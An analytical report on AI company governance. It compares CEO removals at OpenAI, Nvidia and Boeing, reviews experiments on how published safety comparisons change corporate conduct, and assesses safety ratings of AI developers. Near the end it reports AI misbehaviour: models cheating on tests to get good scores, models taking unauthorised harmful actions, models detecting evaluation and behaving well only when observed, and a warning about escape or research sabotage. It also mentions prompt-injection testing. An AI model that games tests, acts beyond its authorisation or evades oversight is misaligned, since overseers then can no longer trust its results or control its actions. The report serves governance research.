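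The shares closed that day at $138.81, down 42% from 6 October, according to AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls*. That was lower than the $150.98 they touched on the morning after Huang resigned. Chip shares in general fell sharply on 4 December, so his return was not the only influence, but the directors' decision to take him back had not brought shareholders lasting relief.

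Observers disagreed about what the board would do next. John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, thought it would most likely dismiss Huang, although this would reverse a decision it had made days earlier. Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial expected the directors to wait for the inquiry's findings. The directors had also discussed enlarging the board or replacing some members, according to a Semafor report relayed by IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026). Shareholders will vote on their seats in June 2027. Earlier research found that forcing out a chief executive hurts the directors who do it, and taking Huang back may also hurt Nvidia's directors.

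### Boeing's two departures

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the model.

Boeing's directors seem to have known little about safety before the crashes. In 2021, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn allowed a shareholder suit to go ahead. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board had no regular schedule for discussing it, and that management reported on it only when it chose to. At that stage, Zurn had to assume these allegations were true. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so the allegations never went to trial.

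Boeing's board kept the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, for more than nine months after the second crash. It took the chairmanship from him in October 2019 and gave it to David Calhoun, another director. In November, Calhoun said on television that, from the board's point of view, Muilenburg had "done everything right", but Muilenburg lost his job seven weeks later.

In the meantime, the head of the US aviation regulator had rebuked Boeing for pressing for an unrealistic return date, and Boeing had announced that it would stop building the MAX. In its statement of 23 December, the board said a change of leadership was necessary to restore confidence and repair relationships with regulators, customers and others. It did not say that Muilenburg had managed safety badly. He received no severance pay but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

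Calhoun succeeded him. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the regulator capped production and audited Boeing's factories. The chief executives of several airlines then asked to meet the directors without Calhoun. On 25 March, Boeing announced that he would step down at the end of the year. The chair would also leave, and the head of the commercial aircraft division retired immediately. Calhoun described the departure as his own decision, and the board did not criticise anything he had done.

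Calhoun was 66 and stayed in office for several more months. Earlier researchers' rules of thumb would classify his departure as voluntary, as they did Ray Irani's at Occidental Petroleum. A statistical study using those rules could therefore miss one of the best-known departures after a safety failure.

Boeing changed its pay incentives in stages. When Calhoun took over in 2020, the board offered him a $7 million award tied to milestones that included the MAX's safe return to service and progress on a new aircraft, the 777X. It withheld the award in 2023 because the 777X was late. In 2024, after the door panel accident, Boeing based 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division on safety and quality measures. Previously, 75% had depended on financial results and the other 25% on operating goals that included safety and quality.

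A manager with a target bonus of $100,000 who met every financial goal and missed every other one would have received $75,000 under the old weights and would receive about $40,000 under the new ones. This changes incentives substantially if the measures track real risk and not just completed training. Like Microsoft's security bonus, the new measures concern the company's own performance, so managers' bonuses don't depend on whether Boeing is safer than Airbus.

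### Why two chief executives came back

| Chief executive | Reason the board gave | Staff | Investors | Government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Lack of candour with the board | More than nine in ten demanded his return | Microsoft offered him and the staff jobs | No decisive part | Back within five days |
| Huang, 2026 | Personal behaviour inconsistent with the code of conduct | About 10,000 reported signatures for his return | Some large holders wanted him back | The President lobbied for his return | Back after 11 days, with the inquiry still open |
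| Muilenburg, 2019 | Need to restore confidence | No comparable campaign | Shares rose about 3% when he left | The regulator had rebuked Boeing | Did not return |
| Calhoun, 2024 | None | No comparable campaign | Airline customers had gone over his head | The regulator had capped production | Did not return |

All three boards had the votes to dismiss the chief executive, and none faced a shareholder who could overrule it. The companies differed greatly in how much they stood to lose without their chief executives. OpenAI's directors badly underestimated that loss. The company's value lay largely in staff who could move to Microsoft within days, whereas Boeing would have kept its factories and order book even if its engineers had left.

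This complicates Fisman and colleagues' case for protecting boards from shareholders. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had as much formal protection from shareholders as any board could want. Employees and a business partner still pressured them, though neither held any votes. Anthropic's trustees should therefore not assume that their independence from investors would let them dismiss a chief executive safely. They would also need a successor the staff would accept and reasons they could explain.

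It is hard to judge whether better reasons would have saved OpenAI's directors. Their statement gave employees nothing specific to weigh against a share sale and a popular leader. After five days, Nvidia's board did name a breach of the code of conduct, but it still reversed itself. Neither board published detailed findings before the campaign for reinstatement began.

Boards may still be able to remove a famous founder when large investors want him to go. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber in 2017 after large investors demanded it, and he did not get the job back.

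### What the cases reveal about safety and rivals

Altman's case involved the accuracy of what he told directors about safety reviews, and Huang's involved his conduct and a possible threat to national security. Neither man lost his job because his company's safety practice differed from its peers'. Boeing's chief executives did leave after safety failures, but even there the cause is uncertain. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 aircraft in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while those of Airbus, its only close rival, rose from 800 to 863. The board may have been reacting to the deaths, the lost business or the angry regulator, each of which was a reason for dismissal.

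Boeing's directors also did not need a peer norm to recognize a problem, because two crashes of a new model within five months were alarming without any comparison to Airbus. The case fits the studies of polluters and press scandals, in which boards react to harm that has become public. It does not show how a board would treat the head of a developer that tests less than its rivals and has so far been lucky, or of one that tests more and loses sales.

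The cases are also too few and too unusual to support a general rule. They are well known because the chief executive left and, in two of them, came back. The cases leave out boards that looked into similar complaints and quietly kept the chief executive, cut a bonus or delayed a product. We don't know how OpenAI would have fared under a different leader, or whether Boeing would have become safer if Muilenburg had stayed in charge.

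The absence of a dismissal over relative safety practice is weak evidence too. If one in five forced departures in the AI industry were over relative safety practice, two randomly chosen cases would still include none of them 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Only one of the two cases here concerns an AI developer, and for a single case the chance is 80%.

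## Natural and field experiments: what published comparisons do to conduct

Suppose every AI developer lengthens its testing from four weeks to six in the same year. One may have moved first and the others may have copied it, or they may all have reacted separately to a new law, a frightening accident or a type of model that is harder to test. A chart of testing times would look the same in both cases.

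Economists call this the reflection problem, after a 1993 paper by Charles Manski. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors can see a person and a reflection move together but cannot tell whether one causes the other's movement or something else moves both. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) cites the problem as a reason why peer influence is hard to establish. Among companies, influence can also run both ways, because each company belongs to its rivals' peer group.

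In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used short-term swings in world metal prices to study how a common cause affects safety at US metal mines. When prices rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially, apparently because the production lost to safety work was worth more. Mines selling the same metal would therefore become less safe together even if no manager knew what the others were doing. A surge in demand for AI could shorten testing at every developer in the same way.

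Researchers can separate the effect of published comparisons from other causes when an outside event changes what some companies publish or learn but leaves similar companies unaffected. Suppose injuries fall by 20% at mines that must start publishing their safety records and by 8% at mines that don't have to. If injuries would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage in both groups, causes common to both explain 8 percentage points of the fall at the publishing mines, and publication explains the other 12. The groups are set by a law or an official's rule in a natural experiment, and by researchers at random in a field experiment.

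The experiments described here measure companies' conduct, not whether boards dismiss executives. They can show whether published comparisons change that conduct, but not whether executives acted because they feared their boards.

### Safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a clause to that year's Dodd-Frank Act, which was mainly about banks. The clause required mine owners that file reports with the US securities regulator to include their mines' serious safety citations. Anyone could already find these on the mine regulator's website, but few people visited the site, and it listed mines individually, often under a subsidiary's name.

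*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with 23,533 whose owners did not. Between 2002 and 2013, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the first group relative to the second, and injuries fell by 13%. The first group averaged about eight citations per 100 hours of inspection, so the drop was roughly one citation per 100 hours. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

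The disaster itself might have frightened owners that file reports more than it frightened the others. To check, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but covered every mine, and found that the two groups had responded to it alike. They also considered whether inspectors had become more lenient towards companies that now had more to lose. If so, inspectors should have issued more of the mild citations that owners don't have to report, but they didn't. Leniency also could not explain the fall in injuries.

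Investors probably supplied some of the pressure. Owners must announce within four business days that an inspector has found an imminent danger. Their share prices fell by 0.41% on average around these announcements. Mutual funds reduced their holdings too, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investing. Every quarter, senior executives also had to certify reports containing the safety record.

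The study is good evidence that moving safety figures into a document that investors and directors already read can change behaviour. It is weaker evidence that benchmarking does, because an owner might react to its own bad record without comparing it with anyone else's.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in much of the United States, inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 its regional offices began sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press when an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. Under an earlier version of this practice, a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, was fined $73,275 and appeared in the local paper the same day.

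Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied how workplaces responded when OSHA issued a press release about a fine at another workplace. OSHA did this only for fines above a cutoff, so a workplace fined $41,000 got a press release and one fined $39,000 did not, though the two were probably much alike. OSHA had not disclosed the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay just below it.

In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) found that one press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a fall of 73%. Serious accidents there also became less common. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by 28% to 48%. The published article estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The draft's conservative estimate was 40, so the exact number is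 uncertain, but it is large either way.

The neighbours were trying to avoid the fate of the workplace in the news, not to copy it. Johnson found an improvement only where labour unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union, which suggests that employers feared how workers would use the information. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect.

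Violation counts don't measure how far a workplace exceeds the legal minimum for safety. If a workplace used to exceed that minimum and then relaxed to it, its count would still be zero. Johnson's main result therefore shows that less safe workplaces improved, but it could not have detected a decline among those that had exceeded the minimum. Publicity about one AI developer's failure might likewise make the others more careful, provided there is a rule they could be caught breaking.

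### Greenhouse gases and the plant next door

Tomar comes closest to isolating benchmarking. The United States has required thousands of large industrial sites to measure their greenhouse gas emissions since 2010, but the government did not publish the first figures until January 2012. Tomar compared these sites with Canadian ones, many of which had disclosed their emissions since 2004. After publication, emissions from the US sites fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian sites. Emissions per unit of output fell by a similar amount, so the drop was not simply due to lower production. Measuring emissions and reporting them privately to the government had produced no significant reduction.

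Tomar also used the delay in publication to test whether managers used their rivals' figures. In 2012 managers could see one another's emissions for 2010, but not yet for 2011. Sites that had emitted more per unit of output than local competitors in 2010 cut their emissions more during 2012. The unpublished 2011 figures did not predict the cuts once Tomar controlled for the 2010 figures. If these sites had just been returning to normal after a bad year, the 2011 figures should have predicted the cuts better.

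Other results are consistent with this. Sites whose owners regularly looked up other companies' financial filings cut emissions by about 7 percentage points more than other sites. Industrial processes also became more like those of cleaner competitors and less like those of dirtier ones. Some managers may therefore have converged because they learned better methods from their rivals' figures, rather than because they feared standing out.

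Emissions within an industry also became more alike, with the spread narrowing by 20% or 31% depending on the measure. A lower average and a narrower spread still do not reveal what the cleanest sites did. The invented figures below give two outcomes that both resemble Tomar's results:

| Site | Emissions before | After, if the cleanest site holds steady | After, if the cleanest site relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
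| Cleanest | 60 | 60 | 64 |
| Middle | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Dirtiest | 140 | 116 | 119 |
| Average | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Gap between cleanest and dirtiest | 80 | 56 | 55 |

A poor position was more strongly linked to later cuts among the dirtier half of sites. That fits the first outcome somewhat better but does not rule out the second. The difference hardly matters for greenhouse gases, because a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from, but it could matter a great deal for AI, since the most careful developer may also have the most dangerous model.

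### How companies respond to ratings

A rating adds a judgement to the figures. KLD, the research firm whose social ratings Hubbard and colleagues used in their study of dismissals, gradually rated more companies, and *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied those it rated for the first time. Companies with poor environmental ratings went on to reduce their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response where improvement was cheap or would benefit the company more.

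Ratings may also affect unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, measured the share of each company's peers that KLD rated. Companies with a higher share of rated peers often reduced their toxic emissions more. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, this held for rated companies and could extend to unrated ones. An unrated company may expect to be rated later, learn from highly rated competitors, or pick up new expectations through its trade association. The size of the effect depended on the company's own rating and often on local competition and regulation.

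This is weaker evidence than Johnson's or Tomar's because KLD chose which companies to rate, and the industries where it rated many companies may have faced other pressure to clean up.

Many polluters also had cheap ways to improve. Sharkey and Bromley mention an electrical equipment company that reduced its copper emissions by cutting wire more accurately, which lowered its margin of error from 10% to 7%. AI developers have some equally cheap options, such as publishing the results of tests they have already run, but delaying a profitable model would cost them more.

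A better rating may not mean better conduct. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared KLD's environmental ratings with companies' records. KLD's listed "concerns" summarised past pollution fairly well and were weakly associated with later pollution, but its "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution. A company could therefore earn more strengths without polluting less, and ratings of AI developers that give credit for well-written policies might have the same fault.

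### When the leaders learn that they are ahead

The clearest demonstration that a comparison can worsen the conduct of those doing better than average is a study of household electricity use, *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007). The researchers left notes on the doors of about 290 homes in San Marcos, California, telling each household how much electricity it had used and how much its neighbours used on average. Households above the average then cut their use by about 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, while those below it increased theirs by about 0.9.

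If half the households were on each side of the average, the net saving would be less than 0.2 kilowatt-hours per household. Someone who looked only at the overall change could conclude that the notes had almost no effect, even though both groups had moved towards the norm.

Some households, chosen at random, also got a hand-drawn face on their note, smiling if they used less than average and frowning if they used more. The face removed the harmful effect. Low users who received a smile did not significantly increase their consumption, and high users who received a frown still cut theirs. Unusually low users tend to drift back up with or without a smile, so that drift cannot explain the difference between low users who got one and those who didn't.

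Approval may affect companies differently from households because shareholders are watching. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes companies that gave less to charity after being rated as generous. In the early 1990s, KLD began to label large US companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity. It hoped the others would give more, but they did not respond. The labelled companies cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

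Comparison thus lowered the average, much as the penalty for exceeding the norm did in the earlier example of three companies. A return to normal is unlikely to explain the drop, because the generous companies had given more than the others for many years before the ratings began.

Lewis and Carlos think managers wanted to avoid the label. Many investors at the time believed a company should only make money for shareholders, and managers were wary of the attention that public praise would bring. Financial analysts and institutional investors eventually did penalise companies with favourable ratings. However, giving fell to almost exactly the level that earned the label, so some companies may instead have wanted to keep it while giving as little as possible.

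These explanations call for different remedies. If leaders cut back because they learn that others do less, praise may stop them, as the smiling face did. If they cut back because praise annoys their investors, more praise would make them cut back further. And if they only want a pass mark, the rater should use a scale that keeps rewarding improvement.

Companies that are ahead of their rivals do not always slip back once comparisons are published. In *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, Grewal studied 150 British companies that already published their greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily when a 2013 rule required all listed British companies to do so. They reduced their emissions by 11.8% relative to 281 foreign companies that also published voluntarily. An AI developer that publishes its safety practice before its rivals must is in a similar position to the British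 companies.

Before the rule, these companies could compare themselves only with other volunteers. Those whose ranking worsened once everybody's figures were available cut their emissions more, particularly if they already considered climate change a risk to their reputation. Grewal recognised that companies might also discover they had been doing more than necessary and ease off. The estimates imply that companies whose ranking improved made smaller cuts, not that they polluted more.

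One difference between the two cases is how investors saw the practice. They saw charity as giving away shareholders' money, but lower emissions as some protection against future carbon taxes and bad publicity. Similarly, whether a leading AI developer cuts its safety work back towards the norm may depend on whether its directors see that work as generosity or as protection.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI developers

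The comparisons that improved conduct used numbers that outsiders could check, such as citations, injuries or tonnes of gas. Site managers certified their own emissions, but the government ran automatic checks and could fine them up to $37,500 a day for false reports. AI developers have no equivalent number. Even a reliable count of serious incidents would be too small to show much about whether conduct had improved. If all developers together had 20 a year, a 13% fall like the one in mining injuries would remove fewer than three incidents, and chance alone could easily change the total by four or five. A developer that searched harder for incidents would also look worse than one that didn't.

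Most of these numbers also measured conduct that the law regulated. US inspectors must visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times. Enforcement against one company can also influence others. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers*, found that companies released fewer chemicals after high-profile lawsuits in their industry, although their financial performance suffered. AI developers face no comparable inspection schedule, and the law sets no minimum standard for much of their safety work.

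The prospect of a law may be enough to make companies respond to published comparisons. Sites in states whose senators supported climate legislation cut their emissions by about 5% more than others, even though nobody had penalised a site under the greenhouse gas programme and Congress had become much less likely to put a price on emissions. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the public. AI developers that expect strict regulation could have a similar reason to avoid looking worse than their rivals.

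Publicity can also work through people who can penalize bad conduct, such as the investors who sold mining shares or the workers in Johnson's study. OpenAI's staff had that power in 2023, but they used it to bring Altman back. The workers whom employers feared in Johnson's study were themselves at risk from unsafe conditions, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. Investors can sell their shares in a listed developer, but they cannot replace the board at Anthropic or OpenAI.

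Factories and mines also have many peers, while there are only a few leading AI developers. But the emissions cuts were largest where competing sites had used different processes, so even a small group of AI developers might learn a lot from one another if their safety methods differ. The effect would be harder to measure, because if a law made every leading developer publish the same safety figures, there would be no similar companies left to compare them with, and researchers would face the reflection problem again.

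Finally, mines and factories could improve without falling behind competitors. The mines' extra labour costs came to about 0.9% of revenue. An AI developer whose revenue doubles every year would fall nearly 6% below its planned revenue if a delay set its growth back by one month, and the gap would remain unless it caught up. Mines and factories are therefore a better guide to how published comparisons affect cheap safety measures than to how they affect decisions to delay a model.

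## Ratings and disclosures: how AI developers' safety practice and spending compare

Directors have few ways to compare their company's safety practice with its rivals'. Developers publish no common measure of it, so outside groups rate them using what they disclose. The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, hopes to put developers under "reputational pressure" by making their practices comparable. The July 2026 edition is the fourth since 2024.

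### The AI Safety Index

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities. The current harms domain covers incidents, privacy, military use and models' results on safety tests. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling much more capable models. Governance covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. The other two domains are safety frameworks and information sharing.

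The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts assigned the grades: the AI researchers Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who leads an advocacy group. They graded only the domains they knew well and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

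| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 | Governance, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | D |
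| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

No company got more than a D+ in existential safety. Several reviewers are outspoken critics of the industry, and Krueger called its lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The reviewers' views may make the grades harsh but should affect the ranking less, since the same people grade every company.

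The leaders have improved since the first edition. In 2024, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) got a D+ or lower, according to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

More recently, grades have tended to fall. Of the eight companies in both of the two latest editions, four got a lower grade, three kept the same one and only Meta improved. xAI and DeepSeek, which were already weak, dropped to an F, so the gap between the best and worst companies grew. None of the three predictions about comparison was that the weakest companies would fall further behind. We can't conclude that the index caused this, because there is no similar group of ungraded developers for comparison. The institute also added two indicators, on major incidents and military use,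 and one new reviewer, which may have affected the grades.

Small changes in letter grades mean little. A C+ requires 2.3 points, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If four reviewers graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, the domain average would have risen by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.04, enough for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed.

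The reviewers judge companies against fixed standards, not against one another, so Anthropic's chief executive could truthfully tell the directors either that the company came first out of nine or that it got a C+. A board that hears only the ranking may conclude that the company can ease off, as households did after learning that they used less electricity than their neighbours.

### What safety frameworks promise

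Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

A framework could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A company that never mentions a practice gets 0%, and one that describes it moderately well gets 50%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it is willing to accept from each kind of risk, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons. No company reached 25% for defining its tolerance for risk.

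Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues stress that they chose a demanding standard, because AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety.

The twelve companies' scores for board oversight are the most relevant to chief executives. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. A board that compared its own role with those of boards at these companies would find that most of the companies write down almost nothing about it. Other checks on management were also rare. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

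The board scores are a poor guide to who can restrain a chief executive. Anthropic's trust is a stronger check than most of its rivals have, but Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for what the framework itself described. Naver scored 90% for board oversight but 10% overall.

Scores can also go out of date when developers change their frameworks. The 34% is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute has since urged Anthropic to reverse the new version's weaker commitments on pausing.

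### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they reveal about their foundation models, the large models on which many products are built. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

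AI companies have become less transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Their average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed especially little about training data, computing resources and what happens after a model's release.

The drop in the average score from 58 to 40 probably overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators more demanding and scored four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. If nine companies had stayed at 58 and four newcomers had scored 20, the average would have fallen to 46 without any company becoming less transparent.

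Transparency scores also depend on companies' co-operation. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic. In the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators while the researchers were preparing the scores. The average score rose by 21 points that year, so much of the gain may have come from companies answering the researchers' questions. These disclosures help outsiders, but they don't show that any company made a model safer.

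### Whether the ratings measure documents or conduct

All three ratings depend heavily on documents. The framework evaluation uses only documents, and the transparency index is designed to reward disclosure. The AI Safety Index also includes safety test results and a record of incidents, but the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess basic matters such as how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft.

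Companies' answers to the survey show that what a company does can differ from its written safety framework. OpenAI told the institute that it was still implementing its framework, while Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own. The reviewers gave OpenAI the better grade for frameworks, a C+ against a C. They may have been right, because a demanding framework that a company has partly carried out can be worth more than a lax one that it follows completely. But an outsider cannot tell from the grade how demanding a framework is or how fully the company has carried it out.

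The ranking also changes if we look only at current harms, the domain closest to conduct. Meta is fourth overall, but on current harms it falls behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a safety framework. Six of the nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for current harms, and only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did worse on sharing information.

A company can therefore gain by publishing more, provided it publishes specifics. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best provision on each criterion from the twelve existing ones would score 54%, three times the median. They meant to encourage companies by showing that stronger commitments are feasible, but the result also implies that a company could come first by copying its rivals' best paragraphs. Governance is the easiest place to do this. If a median company raised its governance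 score from 20% to 75%, which the best existing provisions would earn, its total would rise by about 14 points to 32%, close behind OpenAI.

Knowing what raters look for probably helps too. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi that came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. G42 may simply have taken good advice, but the researchers cannot check whether it follows its framework. In the AI Safety Index, completing the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, which may explain part of its fall.

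Publishing specific safety limits can also backfire. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework set numerical limits on what its models could do, and that Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks when xAI released it in July 2025. The final framework, published in August, omitted those limits, which made xAI's promise harder to break and removed one way for outsiders to see that its models had become more dangerous.

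### Whether the raters agree

Five developers appear in both the AI Safety Index and the framework evaluation. The two overall rankings are almost the same:

| Developer | AI Safety Index, overall | Framework evaluation, overall | AI Safety Index, governance | Framework evaluation, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | C- | 12% |
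| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | F | 16% |

Meta and Google DeepMind rank in opposite order in the two ratings, but only one percentage point separates them in the framework evaluation. The ratings differ more on governance, where Google DeepMind is third of the five in the index and last in the framework evaluation.

This is weaker evidence than two independent ratings would be, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its own reviewers did the scoring. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences between ratings to scope, since other raters also count published research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments than Google DeepMind's, which relies more on discretionary wording.

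Direct tests of models rank developers less consistently. The start-up Gray Swan has launched a tracker with 17 such tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures how often a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google did best on another test, which hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time.

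These results broadly support the high rankings of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they place Google DeepMind at the top or the bottom depending on the test and the model. A single grade for a company hides this variation. Gray Swan's independence is also open to question. It says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases. Nvidia, whose models did badly, is helping Gray Swan develop new tests.

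### Whether the scores gave warning of trouble in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead both ratings, were among several developers to disclose in 2026 that their models had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic concedes in the first risk factor of its prospectus, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, that its models have behaved in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed".

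The rankings would have been a poor predictor of which companies reported such incidents. But reported incidents are an unreliable test of a rating, because careful developers look harder for incidents and are more willing to publish them. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 20 and detects 10%. If both report everything they detect, the public record shows eight incidents at the safer company and two at the more dangerous one. OpenAI and Anthropic also run some of the most capable models, which can do more when they go wrong.

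The ratings were better at identifying the kind of failure to expect. Stelling and colleagues found the industry's safeguards against losing control of models "vastly underdeveloped", and both leading companies got only a D+ for existential safety, a domain that includes monitoring models inside the company. OpenAI itself said in its survey answers that outside testers finished only after staff were already using the model widely. It also warned that a model skilled at cyberattacks might succeed if it tried to escape or to sabotage research.

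A board could have learned from this that its company had a serious weakness, even if no rival was doing better.

Testing models directly might not have revealed more. A model may detect when it is being tested, which Anthropic's draft prospectus calls a "significant limitation" in the company's ability to assess safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A model that behaves well only when observed would get good scores from both Gray Swan and its own developer.

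### What developers disclose about safety spending

Boards would find it much harder to compare safety spending, because developers disclose so little of it. The AI Safety Index surveyed companies on how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Of the five that replied, only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or projects without giving numbers. Z.ai's figure is for a team that works on making current products safe, such as by blocking attempts to get round their safeguards, rather than on longer-term research.

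Anthropic has disclosed more than most AI developers. It said in a company post that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during a sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research and development. The Indian Express reports both figures and says Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it had spent on safety research. In the draft, Anthropic warned investors that such research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff, and that the return on it was unclear.

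The 6% can be converted into dollars only roughly. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Six percent of that is about $540 million, but the total includes the cost of running Claude for customers. If research used half of the total, the safety share would be about $270 million, excluding salaries. The 6% also comes from one week in July, which may not be typical.

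Spending figures also leave out some of the most expensive precautions. According to its prospectus, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in six months, or about $2.7 billion a month. A delay that cost it a tenth of one month's revenue would be as expensive as $270 million of safety research, but would not appear in any safety budget. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the prospectus how much it is willing to give up for safety. A company has an obvious reason to do that when seeking investors, but a reason to emphasize its sacrifices when recruiting people who care about safety.

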